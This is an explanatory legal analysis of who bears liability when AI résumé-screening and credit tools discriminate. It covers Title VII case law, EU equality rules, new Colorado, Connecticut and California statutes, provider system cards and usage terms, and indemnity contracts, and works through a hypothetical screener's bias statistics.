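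Knowing about a bias can affect liability as well as blame. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a *Harvard Law Review* chapter, gives the example of a résumé-screening algorithm that Amazon built but, by the chapter's account, didn't use. In 2015 Amazon discovered that the algorithm penalised women. If the company had used the algorithm, it might have argued that the tool met a business need and had no good alternative. That defence would have been much less convincing if someone at Amazon knew about the bias, because adjusting the algorithm was an obvious alternative.

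To show that a fairer alternative existed, someone has to build one and measure its accuracy and the gap it leaves between groups. The vendor is best placed to do this. Upstart, for example, was the only party that could retrain the model its banks shared. Yet under Title VII the claimant has to identify the alternative and show that the employer refused to adopt it. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter warns that as AI becomes ubiquitous, claimants may struggle to argue that a process without AI would meet an employer's needs. But the alternative can also use AI, as in the invented screener, where a neutral prompt reduces the matched-pair gap from 3.0 points to 1.0.

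The timing of a change matters too. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after seeing large racial disparities. The Court accepted that employers may consider fairness to all groups when designing a test. A vendor that rewrites a prompt before the next hiring round therefore faces less legal risk than an employer that cancels a completed round because of the successful applicants' race.

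### When only the provider can run the model

Even an employer's complete logs may not be enough to identify the base model as the source of a discriminatory outcome.

Suppose the provider replaces the invented screener's base model and retires the old version before anyone has run matched pairs on it. The vendor tests the new version and finds a gap of 1.2 points. In the employer's logs, the gap in pass rates falls from 9 points to 7.2 among the next 10,000 applicants. Each of those two gaps has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the 1.8-point drop has a standard error of about 1.3. The drop could easily be due to chance, or to a change in who applied.

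If the provider kept the old weights, it can run 2,000 pairs through the old version and find the 3.0-point gap. The difference between the versions would again be 1.8 points, with a standard error of about 0.9 if the two samples were independent and less if the same pairs went through both. No change in the applicants could explain that difference, so in this case the provider's evidence is better than anything the employer has.

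But the provider would still need the logged inputs. Although it can rerun a preserved model years later, no one can recover unsaved prompts. This is a good reason to secure the logs first, even when the provider's test will eventually decide the case.

The provider would also be testing its own product, so the investigator needs a way to check the result. The investigator can, for example, mix in several hundred logged résumés without telling the provider which they are. If the provider ran the right version, the new scores for those résumés should match the original scores about as closely as two replays normally match each other.

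### What providers publish about bias

Providers publish some evidence without being asked, including system cards, which describe their tests of a new model. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes the results on its usage policy, user wellbeing, child safety, and bias and integrity collectively as comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes results on a similar set of tests as mixed compared with Mythos 5. Neither statement gives an employer a figure for bias in hiring.

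The bias tests are also a poor match for a résumé screener. The bias section of one Anthropic card has three parts: political even-handedness, election integrity, and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. Some of that benchmark's questions, like the earlier one about which latecomer was the secretary, can't be answered from the text. A model that correctly answers "unknown" to these might still score a résumé lower when the name on it is changed, because "unknown" isn't an option when the model is asked for a score out of 100.

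Providers can test decisions more directly. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), researchers at Anthropic used a language model to write 70 decision scenarios, including loan applications, and varied the person's age, sex and race. With no precautions in place, Claude 2 favoured women and non-white people in some scenarios. A provider can therefore find out that race may affect its model's decisions without knowing who its customers are.

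Even a test of real deployments would reveal little about any one of them if the provider published only an average. Suppose a provider measured the gap in 100 hiring systems built on the same model and found an average of 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the average is 2 ÷ √100, or 0.2 points, so the provider knows the average fairly precisely. But if the gaps follow a bell curve, about 11% of the systems have a gap of 3 points or more, and the average doesn't show which employers' systems those are.

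A published result is more useful as evidence of foresight. A bad score shows that the provider was warned, and a change between two versions gives vendors a reason to run their own tests. But the card must cover the version the vendor used. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1's successor on 9 November 2026, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), so even a card from September 2026 may not describe the model behind a current decision.

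Usage terms are another public record of what a provider expected. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment and credit without human review. Anthropic's 2025 policy listed résumé screening and loan approvals as high-risk uses. It required a qualified person to review the output and the customer to disclose the use of AI. Anthropic said these requirements covered consumer-facing uses, not those between businesses, so it is debatable whether they applied to a tool whose scores only recruiters see.

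The invented screener rejects everyone below the cutoff without human review, so it would have broken OpenAI's 2025 terms. The provider could use this to argue that the vendor or employer was at fault. But the same terms show that the provider knew customers might use its models for hiring, and they don't show that it looked for violations. Human review also doesn't remove a gap if recruiters just follow the scores.

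### Proving a cause when the parts are inseparable

Title VII normally requires claimants to trace a disparity to each particular practice they challenge. Under an exception Congress included in 1991, a court may treat the whole decision process as one practice if the claimant shows that its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis".

It isn't obvious what would satisfy this exception. The invented screener's prompt and library interact, but an investigator can change either one and measure the effect, so the employer could argue they are separable. The claimant could reply that 1.5 points of the gap come from the two together, and challenge them as one practice. If nobody saved the prompts, the claimant could argue that nobody can now analyse the parts separately. The statute doesn't state whether lost records are enough, but a rule that they are never enough would reward employers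 for keeping poor logs.

An employer that tests its components and proves that a specific practice did not cause the disparity doesn't have to justify that practice. For example, if the gap stayed the same with an empty library, the employer could remove the library from the case. But a test that separates the components undermines the employer's later argument that the claimant has failed to identify the one responsible.

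Claimants can avoid some of this by defining the practice broadly. Chang recounts that in *Mobley*, Judge Lin treated the use of Workday's AI recommendations "to score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" as a "unified policy". That may be enough to sue over a tool as a whole, but it doesn't help a vendor and a provider settle which of them produced the gap.

The exception for inseparable elements appears only in Title VII. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court held that workers who bring a disparate-impact claim under the federal age discrimination law must isolate the specific practice responsible for the disparity. The workers in the age discrimination collective action against Workday may therefore need more precise evidence than people who sue over race or sex.

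A harmful step can be unlawful even if the final result is balanced. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 26 of 48 Black candidates for promotion passed a written exam (54%), compared with 206 of 259 white candidates (80%). The state then promoted 11 of the 48 Black candidates (23%) and 35 of the 259 white candidates (14%). The Supreme Court held that this overall result was no defence against a claim from Black candidates who had failed the exam, because Title VII protects each person's opportunities, not just the overall result for their group.

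The same reasoning applies to the hypothetical screener's cutoff. Even if recruiters called 600 people from group A and 400 from group B, which is 10% of each group, the employer couldn't use those equal rates to defend the gap at the screening stage. Chang extends the argument to tools that only recommend candidates, on the grounds that a recruiter's formal power to disagree doesn't cure a biased recommendation that drives the decision.

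*Teal* applies less clearly to components inside the screener. The exam in that case was a barrier each candidate had to pass, but applicants never face the prompt or the fine-tuning separately. If fine-tuning lowered group B's scores and the prompt raised them by the same amount, the two groups might pass at equal rates. A court could reasonably decide that *Teal* didn't cover the fine-tuning on its own.

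EU law helps claimants earlier in a case than Title VII does. Under the EU's equality directives, once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the respondent has to prove that none occurred. This is why VU Amsterdam needed evidence about its exam software. Under Title VII, the employer has to justify a practice only after the claimant has proved that it causes a disparity.

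Two rulings from the EU's Court of Justice suggest how this could work for opaque software. *Danfoss* (1989) concerned a pay system that employees couldn't understand. The Court held that if women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system didn't discriminate. The women didn't have to identify the pay criterion responsible. In *Meister* (2012), the Court held that a rejected applicant had no right to information about the person who got the job, but that an employer's refusal to disclose anything could help establish a presumption of discrimination.

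These rules determine who loses when evidence is missing, not which component caused the gap in outcomes. An employer might lose because its vendor refused to run a test, even if the provider's model caused the gap. The employer would then have a strong reason to demand better access from its vendor.

### How four laws divide the duties

Four recent laws give the companies different duties to keep records, share information and answer for discrimination. The EU AI Act and the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) cover both hiring and credit. California's rules and the relevant parts of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), or Senate Bill 5, cover employment.

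| Law | Who has the builder's duties | What changes if a deployer modifies the system | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The company that supplies the finished system, or puts it into use, under its own name | The deployer takes on those duties if the modification is substantial or gives a general system a high-risk purpose | Hiring and credit duties from 2 December 2027 |
| California's employment rules | No separate category; a vendor can be liable as the employer's agent | Nothing, since the employer is already liable | Since 1 October 2025 |
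| Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 | Anyone who develops a hiring tool or "intentionally and substantially" modifies one | The deployer can become a developer | Discrimination provisions since 1 October 2026; disclosures for tools deployed from 1 October 2027 |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Sellers of decision tools and makers of components intended for them | The deployer can become a developer, unless it keeps the tool for internal use | Decisions from 1 January 2027 |

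The laws differ most when an employer writes its own prompt telling a general chatbot to score résumés. In the EU, the employer takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider as well as those of a deployer, because it has given a general system a high-risk purpose. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* supports the EU's approach because it ties a company's duties to its influence over the output. In Colorado, the employer has a deployer's duties but avoids a developer's if it doesn't make the tool available to anyone else. California's rules make it liable for discrimination as the employer, no matter who wrote the prompt.

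Changing a job description in a vendor's screener would not normally have this effect. Under the EU Act, a substantial modification is one that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. When a new company takes over the duties, the original supplier must still cooperate and provide information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Fine-tuning can also make a company responsible for the general model itself, but 2025 guidance from the European Commission suggests a threshold of a third of the computing power used to train the original, far more than fine-tuning on old résumés would use.

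Colorado's law distinguishes most clearly between the company that makes a component and the company that sells the tool. A company counts as a developer if it designs, markets or contracts for a component to be part of a decision tool. It doesn't count if someone else integrates the component without its actual knowledge, or if an unaffiliated company changes the system's intended use. A provider that has signed a contract with a résumé-screening vendor would therefore find it hard to avoid counting as a developer, but one that sells general access might avoid it.

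Connecticut has no similar clause for components. A developer there must give the deployer the information it needs for its notices to applicants, but only if someone marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool to influence employment decisions. Chang quotes California's definition of an agent as anyone who acts for an employer, "directly or indirectly", to exercise "a function traditionally exercised by the employer". "Indirectly" might cover a provider that runs a model for a vendor, though the provider could reply that it supplied text to the vendor and exercised no hiring function.

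The Colorado law also requires courts hearing discrimination cases under state law to divide responsibility among developers and deployers according to their "relative fault". A developer is liable only if its tool materially influenced the decision and the deployer used it in a way the developer had intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. In *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law*, the law firm Cozen O'Connor therefore considers it critical for developers to state their intended uses clearly.

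The statute gives no formula for relative fault. In the base-model swap, one investigator could attribute 17% of the hypothetical gap to the provider and another could attribute 80%, but neither figure measures fault. A court would also need evidence of what each company knew. The law should make that evidence easier to get, because it requires developers to tell deployers about updates likely to affect the tool's results and to keep records of versions and notices. In the earlier example of the model that marked down career breaks, the vendor would probably have had to notify the employer of the switch.

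Usage terms may matter more under this law, which excludes general chatbots if nobody markets or configures them for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibits such uses. A policy like OpenAI's from 2025, which allowed such uses with human review, might not qualify.

Neither Colorado nor Connecticut gives applicants a new right to sue over missing notices. Only the attorneys general can enforce the notice requirements, but applicants can still sue under existing discrimination laws. A company's use of an automated tool is not a defence in either state.

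### Disclosure, secrecy and the fear of testing

Colorado's exception for providers without actual knowledge gives them a reason not to ask what their customers are building. By contrast, Raman, Shen and colleagues propose in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that providers disclose which deployers use their models and in what fields. They argue that without this information, each company can deflect blame onto another.

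They also want deployers to disclose their users' demographic groups, how the system uses each person's history, and what people use it for. They don't ask providers to guarantee a fair model, partly because researchers don't yet know how far bias in a base model carries over. Removing every association with race could also harm useful applications, such as finding old clauses in property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying homes.

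A register of who supplies whom would be cheap and useful for attribution. A rejected applicant could find out whether an employer's vendor used a particular model, and an investigator could look for the same gap in outcomes at other employers. But the register would only identify which companies to ask. It would not show which of them produced the gap.

Companies may object that even a customer list is commercially sensitive. Raman and colleagues answer that regulators or certification bodies could hold the information instead of publishing it. This works well for discrimination cases, where the evidence needs to reach a court's expert but not competitors. It is less useful to applicants still deciding whether to sue.

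Both new state laws protect trade secrets but require a company that withholds information to say so. Connecticut's law also requires the company to give its basis for withholding. A claimant's lawyer could learn from such a notice what to request in discovery.

The privacy objection is stronger. Collecting group labels can put people such as non-citizens at risk of surveillance. Raman and colleagues recommend keeping the labels separate from other data and restricting who can analyse them. An employer could, for example, have an outside auditor link race to scores and report back only the totals, though totals for small groups can still reveal individuals.

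They also worry about the burden on small companies. Their one-page summary proposes oversight in proportion to a company's computing resources, staff and reach. It rejects a threshold based on computing power alone, because computing power doesn't measure the context in which a model can do harm. For example, a small employer can use a model that someone else trained to reject thousands of people.

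Companies also fear that a test will become evidence against them. The Amazon example shows that this fear is rational, since knowing about a gap makes it harder to justify leaving it in place. Workday used attorney-client privilege to withhold its tests from its opponents, but the privilege also makes favourable results hard to use.

Connecticut's law gives employers a reason to test openly. A court or the state's human rights commission may consider the quality, efficacy, recency and scope of a company's anti-bias testing, the results, and the company's response. According to BABL AI, an AI auditing firm, California applies the same six factors. An employer that found a gap and fixed it should therefore be in a better position than one that never looked. But testing doesn't guarantee immunity, so an employer that found a gap and did nothing could be worse off.

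The Connecticut business association CBIA opposed these provisions, warning in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* that they could discourage small employers in particular from using technology designed to reduce bias. The risk is real for an employer that can't afford a good test. But blaming software was never a reliable defence, and an employer that believes its tool reduces bias can now offer evidence of that.

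### What an indemnity can shift

An indemnity is a contractual promise by one company to cover another's legal losses. Chang considers indemnities the normal way to divide the cost of discrimination claims and notes that Workday already negotiates them with its more than 10,000 enterprise customers. Coverage from a provider may be harder to get, since the indemnities in OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms in 2025 mainly covered intellectual property claims, not discrimination claims.

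Suppose a court awards rejected applicants $1 million and finds the vendor 60% at fault and the employer 40%. The vendor pays $600,000 and the employer pays $400,000. If the vendor had promised to cover all the employer's losses, it would also owe the employer that $400,000. If the promise were capped at $250,000, the employer would bear the remaining $150,000.

The promise binds only the companies that signed it. Applicants can still sue the employer, and the promise doesn't show which component caused the gap. It is also worth little if the vendor runs out of money, which could happen if one flaw in a shared model led to claims against hundreds of customers at once.

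From 2027, Colorado will void these promises where they protect a developer or deployer from damages for its own acts in violation of the state's discrimination laws, so in Colorado the employer in the example would have to pay its $400,000. A deployer can still agree to cover a developer's losses if the developer met its documentation duties and the deployer used the tool in a way the developer hadn't intended. Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their AI vendor contracts immediately.

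Companies can also still buy insurance, and the ban doesn't mention damages under federal law or another state's law. Its effect on contracts between providers and vendors is less certain because both might be developers, while the text refers to contracts between "a developer and deployer" and to contracts for using the technology in decisions.

The ban doesn't affect most other contract terms, including those that secure evidence. An employer can require its vendor to save full prompts, announce model changes and run matched-pair tests on request. The vendor would need similar terms from the model's provider, because it can't promise to rerun a retired model that it doesn't hold.
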